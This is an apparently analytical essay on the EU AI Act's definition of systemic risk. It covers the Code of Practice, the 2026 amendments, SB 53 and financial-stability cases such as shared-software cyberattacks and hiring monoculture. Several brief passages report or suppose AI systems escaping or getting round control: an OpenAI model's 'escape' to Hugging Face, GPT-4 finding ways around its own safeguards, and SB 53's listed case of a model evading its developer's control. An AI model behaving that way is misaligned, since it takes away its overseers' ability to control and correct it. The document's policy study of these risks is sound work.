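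*The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists a two-day deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code also defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. The escape of OpenAI's model to Hugging Face would be at least a near miss if it could have caused serious damage, and it might fall under the five-day deadline, depending on how serious the breach was.

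### What signing the Code proves

Signing the Code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", which would require regulators to treat it as obeying the law unless they could show otherwise. Commentators disagree about this, but Article 55(2) settles it. It grants the presumption to companies that follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, and does not mention one for companies that follow a code of practice. Companies may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

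The Code says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. That wording leaves open whether adherence creates a presumption of compliance, since a presumption can be rebuttable. Lawmakers settled that question in July 2026 with Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which states that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

Signing still gives a company a ready-made way to show what it has done, whereas a company that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". But signing will not protect a company that tests its model carelessly for manipulation.

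### The 2026 amendments and the start of enforcement

Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the definitions in Articles 3(64) and 3(65), the rules on classification and duties in Articles 51 to 55, or the criteria in Annex XIII. The nearest change is to Article 56(6), which previously allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. The Commission now only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

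The rules for high-risk systems changed much more. Lawmakers postponed those for sensitive uses such as hiring by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Union says in the regulation that it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

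The regulation also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the law if it puts a system on the market for this purpose, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. People and companies that use a system break the law only if they use it to make such material. Neither ban depends on the size or capability of the model, so both apply even to a small image generator that falls outside the definition of systemic risk.

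Another change extends the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and critical infrastructure. The Commission already had sole responsibility for the models themselves, so when one company makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it, the same regulator will usually supervise both.

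Lawmakers did not change the timetable for models with systemic risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can still dispute what the definition covers. The Commission follows its own guidelines when enforcing the Act, but its *General FAQ* acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

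## Objections to the AI Act's definition

Stout worries that the term "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) will let regulators put pressure on companies such as Mistral and Anthropic before anyone has shown a tangible harm. Hacker and colleagues think the definition is too narrow and leaves out harms that ought to count. Both objections have some merit, because the definition is restricted to risks "specific" to the most advanced models but can cover a risk to something as broad as "society as a whole".

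### Models and connections

Under the AI Act, a developer looks for systemic risk in what its own model can do. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research on systemic risk, which concentrates on how the parts of a system interact. Financial supervisors, for example, look for systemic risk in the debts between banks and in the investments that banks share.

Suppose three banks each use a different AI model to decide when to sell bonds. Because the developers trained the models on much the same data, all three recommend selling at the same time, and the bond market seizes up. Each developer could have tested its own model carefully and found nothing wrong. Hacker and colleagues call this a multi-model risk, one of four levels at which they think AI can cause systemic failure. The others are a single model that many institutions adopt, a model built into a large platform,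 and a model built into an institution such as a police force.

*A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) objects that the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of models and neglects the settings in which people use them. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software is more dangerous to a country whose electricity companies take a year to install security updates than to one whose companies take a day, but testing the model will not reveal that difference.

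In the Act's defence, a regulator needs somebody to give orders to, and nobody is in charge of "the system". Bank supervisors have the same problem, and they also place extra duties on individual institutions. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has published a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and those banks must hold extra capital. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) gives a reason to treat AI models similarly, which is that they serve as infrastructure for other parts of society, as the largest online platforms do. A model used in thousands of products is a common exposure, and common exposures are one of the two reasons banks fail together.

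But supervisors score a bank on how connected it is to other banks and how easily its customers could replace it, as well as on its size. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act cover a model's abilities and number of users, but not whether hospitals could switch to another model if that one failed. So the need for someone to regulate justifies putting duties on individual developers, but not choosing them mainly by what their models can do.

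Stout thinks the definition has more in common with American negligence law than with finance. Under the "Hand formula", named after the judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. If a €2 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of a €500 million accident, the expected harm is €5 million, and skipping the precaution is negligent. The formula has no term for how harm spreads, so one barge that breaks loose and sinks is enough.

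Stout is right that the Act relies heavily on probability and severity, but the resemblance is only partial. The cost of precautions does not affect whether a risk is systemic under Article 3(65), and the article does require that the risk can spread along the value chain.

### Three readings of "specific"

The requirement that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models has caused the most trouble. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read it.

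On the first reading, the whole category of risk must be new, so help with cyberattacks would not count, because older models can also give some. Almost no risk would meet this definition. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, looked at the dozen or so risks that OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4 and found that researchers had already identified most of them in smaller models. The new risk was that GPT-4, when connected to other systems, could find ways around its own safeguards.

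On the second reading, what must be specific is the level of risk. A risk counts if

P(advanced) × S(advanced) is much greater than P(older) × S(older)

where P is the probability of the harm and S its severity, with the most advanced models and with older ones. Suppose a gang of amateurs has a 1% chance of shutting down a hospital network with the help of an older model and a 6% chance with the newest. The extra five percentage points make the risk specific. If the chance were 6% with either model, the risk would not be systemic, although the hospital would be in just as much danger.

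On the third reading, the capability behind the risk only needs to be in the most advanced models, even if weaker models have it too. The ability to write text would qualify, so a much wider range of harms could count as systemic risks.

| Reading | What must be specific | Help with cyberattacks | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The category of risk | Excluded | Excluded |
| Second | The level of risk | Included, if the newest models help much more | Excluded |
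| Third | Nothing, as long as advanced models have the capability | Could be included | Could be included |

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the second reading prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and it fits Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The rest of the law weighs against the third reading. Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training computation, which would be an odd way to check for a basic ability such as writing a paragraph. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that these capabilities are special to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues' conclusion seems right, since the third reading makes the word "specific" nearly pointless.

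The second reading creates what they call a moving-target problem. Suppose a model released this year is among the most advanced, and 400 hospitals come to depend on it. Two years later its rivals are far better. The hospitals still use the model in the same way and it is no safer, but by definition it no longer has high-impact capabilities, because it doesn't match the most advanced models. If progress stalls and dozens of models perform about equally well, it also becomes unclear which of them are "the most advanced".

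In practice, the fixed computation threshold weakens this objection. The legal presumption still applies to a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, however old it gets, unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. But the threshold determines only which models get the label, not which of their risks the developer must address. Oddly, a risk can fall outside that duty as it becomes more widespread. When one model can help an amateur attack a hospital, the risk is specific to advanced models. Once fifty older models can do the same, the public is in more danger, but the risk is no longer specific to advanced models.

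The idea behind this result is sensible, since restricting a new model achieves little if anyone can download an old one that gives the same help. That is a reason not to waste effort on the new model, but it does not show that the danger has stopped being systemic.

The definition can also miss a specialised model. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a model that designs proteins. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Their judgements were subjective, and they cite other researchers who doubt that such tools add much to the real danger.

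The legal gap around ESM3 is clearer than the danger the model poses. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act, and the Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language as a sign of a general-purpose model. ESM3 works with proteins, not human language, so it appears to fall outside the category. Yet Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission should consider when it designates a model. Lawmakers evidently had biology in mind, but the guidelines exclude a model like ESM3 before the Commission can apply the annex.

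### The Union market

A systemic risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". If a chatbot persuaded 300,000 people in one country that their polling stations had closed, nobody would lose money, and it is hard to see how the market would be affected. The definition might therefore not cover this harm.

Hacker and colleagues also distinguish two readings of the market requirement. Under the narrow reading, only economic effects count. They prefer a broad reading, in which the market is a legal creation with fundamental rights built into it, so serious damage to those rights is damage to the market. The Act's text gives this reading some support because it refers to an impact on the market due to negative effects on fundamental rights, among other things. They admit this is not conclusive, and they want lawmakers to remove the market requirement.

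Palumbo thinks the wording may make no practical difference. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, refers to systemic risks "in the Union" and does not mention the market. Both laws rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU power to regulate the single market, so Palumbo suggests reading both with that aim in mind. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that if lawmakers could pass the DSA under Article 114 without a market test, they did not need one in the AI Act.

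This is the weakest of the objections. Any harm large enough to meet the rest of the definition will probably have some economic effect. A regulator who wanted to act on the polling-station chatbot could point to the cost of rerunning an election, though it would be better not to have to make that argument.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The safety part of the Code of Practice covers only models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Risks to privacy, non-discrimination and other fundamental rights are not on that list. Campaigners argued over this omission throughout the drafting.

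The first draft of the Code of Practice, from November 2024, already had two tiers of risk. In comments on it, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the drafters to name "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk. Instead, by the third draft, in March 2025, they had changed the second tier from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

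CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the Centre for Democracy and Technology, protested to the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen. Its signatories included the children's charity 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19. They objected that risks to fundamental rights, and from child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent, had become "potential considerations" that companies could choose to assess. They answered three arguments for the change:

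- **It made compliance easier.** The drafters wanted companies to be able to build on safety frameworks that many of them already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse material.
- **The harm arises in products.** On this argument, the company that builds a hiring tool is better placed to deal with bias than the developer of the model underneath. The signatories replied that the Act gives the model's developer duties of its own, whatever duties others have, and that some of these harms come from how developers train their models.
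- **The harm is not specific to advanced models.** The signatories replied that the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact, and that lawmakers had never meant to leave fundamental rights out.

Current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act agreed. According to Fortune (2025), they wrote to Virkkunen that voluntary tests might let developers with "more extreme political positions" distort elections. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told the magazine that the political climate might be one reason the draft was weaker.

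The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes these risks as "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. It adds that a gap in the Code would not free a developer from its legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examines those other laws one by one and makes the campaigners' strongest argument. Suppose a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on one of the most advanced models, and the model gives lower scores to applicants who write in a regional dialect. The tool is a high-risk system, so its maker must manage risks to fundamental rights. But Article 9 covers only the risks the maker can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing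 technical information, and the bias is in a model somebody else trained. A shop's customer-service chatbot with the same bias would not be a high-risk system at all.

The other laws have gaps too. The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and imposes no specific duties on fundamental rights. Data-protection law can apply to AI models, but regulators decide case by case whether it does.

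Companies' answers are harder to find. At a March 2025 workshop on the Code's drafting, one participant argued for lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation, but the workshop's rules forbade naming speakers, so this may not have been a company's view. When Meta refused to sign the finished Code that July, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that it went far beyond the Act, but his complaint was about the Code as a whole, not about fundamental rights.

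The drafters had a good case based on the Act's wording. Lawmakers may not have meant to exclude rights, but they wrote that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The campaigners relied on the provision on equivalent impact, but it concerns which models are classified as having systemic risk, not which risks count once a model is classified.

But the same wording does not justify treating fundamental rights as a separate category. On the second reading of "specific", any harm counts if it is much greater with advanced models, and some harms to rights may meet that test. CDT cites research in which larger language models processed African-American English better than smaller ones but also showed more prejudice against its speakers.

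The final Code of July 2025 gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. Developers must now consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their lists, but those risks are still not among the four. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human-rights group that had joined the protests, called the final Code "more balanced" than the drafts but complained that private interests had come first. In Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and his fellow MEP Michael McNamara welcomed the Code as a "compromise". Hacker and colleagues still see a significant gap, because the Code covers fundamental rights only indirectly and it is uncertain whether developers and the AI Office will take that requirement seriously.

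### Who decides what counts

Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same risk and both defend their decision from the text of Article 3(65). Suppose two million teenagers spend their evenings talking to chatbots built on an advanced model instead of to their friends. One company that makes such a model might call this a risk to society as a whole and pay for a study. Another might take no action, reasoning that the risk is not specific to advanced models because weaker ones work just as well as companions.

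Palumbo traces this problem to the word "system". A systemic risk could be a risk from a system, such as a large model, or a risk to a system, such as a country's elections. Palumbo thinks the Act covers both but that the second meaning matters more, since lawmakers would not have needed a new category for ordinary risks from large products. However, while a bank supervisor can at least count loans and capital, no accepted theory explains how society works as a set of connected parts or how an AI model might disrupt it.

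As a result, companies have to decide what "public security" or the good of society requires. These are political questions, and Palumbo calls the power to answer them "quasi-regulatory". The Commission supervises the companies, but this gives it influence over political choices that nobody put to a vote. The EU court's 1958 *Meroni* judgment limits how much discretion lawmakers can hand to other bodies. Palumbo concludes only that lawyers need to examine whether the AI Act exceeds those limits.

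The drafting also has simpler problems. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds the definition ambiguous partly because it uses both "high-impact" and "significant impact". Karathanasis asks whether developers will exploit the ambiguity, for example by accepting that a risk is serious but denying that it is systemic.

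Kutterer calls the Act's definitions "tautologically structured". A model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and a systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities. A model can therefore receive the label before anyone has identified a harm it might cause. To avoid this circularity, Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also pose a systemic risk in fact, which would exclude a model with near-perfect safeguards.

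A vague definition can be useful, since lawmakers agreed on the Act in 2023 and could not have listed everything that the AI agents of 2026 would do. The EU's definition of systemic risk for banks is also vague and refers only to a "disruption" with the potential for serious consequences. Kutterer expected the Code to fill many of the gaps in the Act's definition, and it does so for the four risks it lists.

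Vagueness is a more serious fault in the AI Act than in banking law because of who interprets the vague words. In finance, public authorities decide which banks matter to the system and collect the data to check. Under the Code, developers write their own criteria, which the AI Office reviews, and a company that profits from releasing a model has an obvious reason to read "systemic" narrowly.

### Whom to regulate and what to look for

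Most of these objections assume that the word "systemic" should mean in the AI Act roughly what it means in finance. The main defence of the Act denies this. Hacker and colleagues find it in Kutterer and other scholars, whom they summarise as saying that the label is more about precaution under uncertainty than about threats to a clearly defined system. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

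1. Nobody knows in advance which serious harms the most capable models will make possible.
2. Somebody should look for those harms before a model is released.
3. The developers of the most capable models are few, and they know their models best.
4. The law should therefore give the duty to them, and capability is a reasonable way to pick them out.
5. "Systemic risk" is simply the name for the models this selects, so it need not match the financial term.

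The first four steps are persuasive. Kutterer points out that the rules fall on a small number of companies but benefit everyone who builds on their models. The developer's right to contest the label also fits the argument. Kutterer suggests lawmakers may have included that right because so little was known about the risks unique to these models.

The fifth step fails because the term "systemic risk" does more than select models. Article 55 requires the developers of those models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so the definition also determines what they have to look for. Capability is a good guide to which developers should look but a poor guide to which risks they should look for, since a harm can be serious even if last year's models could also cause it. This double use led to the fight over fundamental rights. The campaigners wanted the most capable models tested for every large-scale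 harm, while the drafters also applied the test of capability to each risk.

Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the question of which developers have duties under Article 55. Lawmakers would define systemic risk by the scale of the harm and how it spreads, without mentioning the most advanced models. They would then decide who has duties using thresholds such as training computation, test results, release date or company size. A small company's image generator might pose a systemic risk, and the law could still exempt the company because the paperwork would ruin it. This would give the real reason for the exemption, whereas the present text implies that small models cannot pose such risks at all.

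Under the proposal, large developers would have more risks to assess and might give each one less attention. The Code could address this by keeping a short list of priorities. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition.

### Other laws and a longer list

The DSA already separates the question of which platforms have duties from the question of which risks they must assess. It decides the first with a threshold of 45 million users, and Article 34 lists the risks: illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic debate, public security, public health, children and people's well-being. A risk does not have to be new or specific to the most advanced platforms. Palumbo notes that the list is open, so a platform may have to assess risks that are not on it.

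The DSA's openness has drawbacks. It never defines "systemic", and critics cited by Hacker and colleagues say this leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms. An early analysis of the platforms' risk reports, cited by CDT, found that the platforms focused more on what users post than on the design of their own services. A developer that sells its model only to other businesses, and runs no very large platform, has no duties under Article 34.

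*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) is broader still. It lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them, based on a review of 86 papers. The categories include loss of control, warfare, discrimination, environmental damage, the concentration of power and harm to non-human beings. The taxonomy works well as a checklist, since a developer who goes through it is unlikely to overlook a whole kind of harm. But it would make a poor legal definition, because almost any large harm from AI would count as systemic, and the word would no longer help a regulator decide what to do first.

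California made the opposite choice. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and signed in September 2025, avoids the word "systemic" and regulates "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

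- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The numbers make this definition much easier to apply, but some of the results are odd. If an AI agent steals $1.5 billion from a bank in one night without supervision, the theft counts. If criminals use the same agent to steal $15,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners over a year, the total is the same, but no single incident comes near the threshold. A nerve-gas attack that killed 60 people in one building would count, although nothing spread and no system stopped working. "Catastrophic" describes such an attack better than "systemic", though most people who worry about AI catastrophes have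 far more than 60 deaths in mind.

| Approach | Who has duties | What counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code | Developers of the most capable or most widely used general-purpose models | Large-scale risks specific to advanced capabilities, with four that signatories must always assess | Harms that older models cause just as easily, and many specialised models |
| DSA, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An open list, including fundamental rights and elections | Models that are not part of a very large platform or search engine |
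| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for the largest companies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one listed incident | Discrimination, disinformation and harm that builds up over many incidents |
| Uuk and colleagues | Nobody, since it is a research taxonomy | 13 broad categories | Very little |

SB 53 also copes better than the AI Act with a baseline that shifts as models advance. Like the Act, it excludes some dangers that a model does not add to. Information does not count if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, which is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. SB 53 therefore excludes instructions for making a nerve agent that are in any university library, but it still counts instructions that people can get only from AI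 models, even when fifty models give them.

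## Which AI risks are systemic on a strict definition

On a strict definition, a systemic risk requires a named system, a way for failure to spread through it, and a loss of function. An attack on software that hundreds of banks share could be a systemic risk in this sense, which bank supervisors have long used. A nerve agent that a terrorist made with the help of AI could kill thousands of people without being a systemic risk.

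Hacker and colleagues use a looser test. They collected definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them:

- Scale: the harm affects a large part of a system.
- Collective harm: the damage is greater than the sum of what each person suffers, for example because people stop trusting an institution.
- Irreversibility: the damage may be long-lasting or permanent.
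- Complexity: the parts of the system are connected, so failures can cascade in ways that nobody fully predicts.

Complexity roughly matches the second requirement of the strict test, and collective harm is a weaker version of the third. The strict test doesn't require irreversibility, so even a failure that lasts a day can pass it.

The criteria have no thresholds, and Hacker and colleagues do not say how many of them a risk must meet. They apply the criteria to discrimination, false outputs and the environmental effects of AI, and find that all three can be systemic. The environmental finding is the most doubtful. The climate is a system, but AI contributes to warming in the same way as steel or air travel, so by this reasoning almost any large industry would pose a systemic risk.

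The four levels at which they think AI can cause systemic failure work in different ways.

| Level | How the failure happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many institutions depend on one model and inherit its errors | The same biased model helps to decide who gets jobs and loans |
| Several models | Different models fail together, often because they learned from similar data | Traders' models all sell during the same panic |
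| Model with platform | A large platform spreads and amplifies what the model produces | Grok's sexual images on X |
| Model with institution | An authority builds a model into its decisions and entrenches its errors | Policing software keeps sending officers to the same neighbourhoods |

The levels describe how a failure arises, not how bad it is. If one model's spelling mistake turns up in the newsletters of 4,000 companies, that is a single-model failure, but no system stops working.

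### Shared software in banking

On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, published a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the board's press release (FSB, 2026), the most immediate concern about the most advanced AI models is their effect on cyber risk. Bailey thinks these models could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks so much that people lose confidence in the whole financial system (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026).

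The mechanism is mostly common exposure, because banks depend on many of the same operating systems, cloud services and payment networks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had already warned in May that AI makes it much quicker and cheaper to find flaws in such software, so attackers are more likely to hit many institutions at once. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes cyber risk as increasingly a matter of "correlated failures".

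Suppose forty banks use the same program to check customers' passwords, and criminals use an AI model to find a way around it. All forty would have to shut down their online payments the next day, even if they had never lent each other money and thirty-nine of them had otherwise excellent security.

A cyberattack on financial institutions could lead to contagion. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026) describes a worst case from Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial institutions' hard drives and repairs could take years. Customers who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money in large numbers, a bank run started by missing records.

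Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" and to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them. He also warned about the financial system's dependence on a few technology providers. A failed bank's customers can often move to another bank, but thousands of banks can't all replace their cloud provider over a weekend.

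AI also gives defenders less time to respond to software flaws. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) explains that people who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish. After publication, attackers used to need weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack, but the newest models reportedly cut this to hours. The fix itself can help attackers, because a model can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out where the flaw was.

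A bank then has to choose between installing the repair at once, which may break something, and testing it first, which leaves the bank open to attack in the meantime. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world and cost the 500 largest American companies by revenue an estimated total of more than $5 billion.

Not every wave of AI-aided attacks on banks would be systemic. The ESRB uses "systematic" for attacks that hit many institutions independently and "systemic" for attacks that together impair the financial system. In one of its invented scenarios, criminals use AI to rob smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. Some of the cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt, and the authorities have to wind up or restructure one bank. The ESRB judges that this has no systemic impact, because the attacks remain local and the rest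 of the system keeps working, and the attacks are not systemic on the strict definition either.

The attack on shared software does pass the strict test, but that only shows what kind of risk it is, not how likely it is. The evidence on likelihood is mixed:

- The Record noted at the time of Bailey's letter that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more repairs, but that nobody had yet seen attackers exploit the newly disclosed flaws widely.
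- In May the IMF took some comfort from the fact that few people had access to the best hacking models, and that specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source programs. It expected both protections to weaken quickly.
- The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes further progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
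- Defenders can use the same models. BIS's *A Mythos moment?* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, acknowledges this but thinks the costs may favour attackers. The ESRB expects defenders to come out ahead in the long run.

Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, add that attack and defence may both become too fast for people to respond to. Stan (2026), in *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*, quotes the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, as saying that models like Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, "can be used to destroy the financial system". The ESRB's first scenario shows how much has to go wrong before that happens.

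### The AI boom as a financial risk

Bailey's second concern is about investment in AI companies, not what AI models can do. Investors have paid high prices for these companies, often with borrowed money, and the companies have invested heavily in one another. In *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, Roland (2026) quotes him as saying that the issue "is not simply that investors are borrowing more". The debt is more dangerous because prices are high and much of the money is in a few connected companies.

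*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) looks at 14 of these circular deals made since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

Such deals worry them because one company's setback can cause losses for others. Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in an AI company, which promises to buy chips worth 30, and a bank lends the chip maker 15 because of that promise. If the AI company can't find enough customers, the chip maker loses its investment and its expected sales, and the bank may not get its 15 back.

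Bailey also warned that several shocks could combine, as these might:

1. An energy shortage raises inflation and interest rates.
2. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits that AI companies hope to make in ten years, so share prices fall.
3. Funds that bought shares with borrowed money have to sell, and prices fall further.
4. Banks that lent to those funds lose money and lend less to everyone else.
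5. In the same week, a cyberattack on a payment network prevents some funds from paying debts that they could otherwise afford.

The fourth step matters because banks may have lent little directly to AI companies. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) suggests that even banks without much direct exposure could suffer through their strong links with investment funds and other non-banks.

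Georgieva called the bursting of an AI bubble a "low probability, very high impact" risk. The Bank of England reported that trouble in one market had so far spread little to others and that the British financial system had been resilient. But it also thought AI financing was making such spread more likely.

A crash in AI shares would not necessarily be systemic either. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency, summarises the IMF's view that falling AI shares, rising bond yields and cyberattacks do not necessarily threaten stability by themselves, but become systemic if market weaknesses amplify them and damage the supply of credit. If AI shares lost half their value and small businesses could still borrow, many investors would be poorer, but the crash would not be systemic in the strict sense.

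A crash in AI investment could meet the strict definition of systemic risk, but it falls outside the AI Act's definition because it would come from debts and share prices, not from a model's capabilities. An investment boom in railways could end in the same kind of crash.

### Ten employers and one hiring model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many institutions rely on the same or similar models and therefore make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is

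0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

If all ten use one model that always gives the same applicant the same answer, the chance is 10%.

| | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrongful rejections | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with at least one wrongful rejection | About 651 | About 100 |
| Applicants whom all ten employers reject | Almost certainly none | About 100 |

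The shared model makes no more mistakes than the separate employers do, but its mistakes all fall on the same people, who cannot find work anywhere. The other 900 do better than before because no one wrongly rejects them. An employer that checked only its own error rate would see no difference.

Real cases will lie somewhere between these extremes. If the ten employers share a single verdict on a fraction *c* of applicants and judge the rest independently, the chance that all ten reject a good applicant is

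P(all ten reject) = 0.1 × c + 10⁻¹⁰ × (1 − c)

With *c* at 0.2, the chance is 2%, about 200 million times the chance with independent mistakes. Even a modest overlap between the employers' tools therefore removes most of the protection an applicant gets from applying widely.

However, employers who buy the same model may still get different verdicts on the same applicant. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, point out that language models are probabilistic and can answer the same question differently each time. If a model rejected one in ten good applicants purely at random, ten employers using it would make independent mistakes. The danger comes from mistakes that depend on the applicant, such as a bias against people with a two-year gap in their careers. Different models can also share these mistakes if developers trained them on similar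 data.

There is some evidence that the type of AI matters. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated two types. Programs using Q-learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error, coordinated closely with one another but were prone to something like bank runs. Large language models were less prone to runs, and their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

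This counts somewhat against the idea that institutions using language models will all act alike. But simulated financial decisions differ greatly from reading CVs, and models that vary when predicting what others will do may still all penalize the same career gap. The experiment does not give a value of *c* for hiring. In finance, Cecchetti and colleagues still rank uniformity third among eleven features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, after the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers.

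The hiring example is not systemic on the strict test. The labour market is the system, and the shared model is a common exposure. But although the result is terrible for about a hundred people, employers still fill their jobs and hardly anyone else notices.

The same arithmetic leads to a different conclusion if the ten employers are instead a country's only banks. Suppose each has a 10% chance of misreading a bad week in the markets and refusing to lend. If their mistakes are independent, all ten almost certainly won't stop lending at once. If they share one model, there is a 10% chance that they all stop, leaving nobody in the country able to get a loan. Monoculture is therefore a way for failure to spread, and whether it creates a systemic risk depends on what stops working when everyone makes the same mistake.

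### Discrimination and false statements at scale

Hacker and colleagues think that discriminatory output becomes a systemic risk when a model repeats the same bias in millions of interactions, because the people affected then face compounding disadvantages in work, housing and credit. A single discriminatory output is not a systemic risk in their view. They add that an apology or an updated model cannot undo years of exclusion.

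The strict test is hard to apply because it requires deciding what a system is for. Suppose every mortgage lender in a country uses a model that refuses nearly all immigrants, including those who could easily repay. The mortgage market still works if its purpose is to supply enough credit for people to buy and sell houses, but it has failed for immigrants as a group if its purpose is to lend to anyone who can repay.

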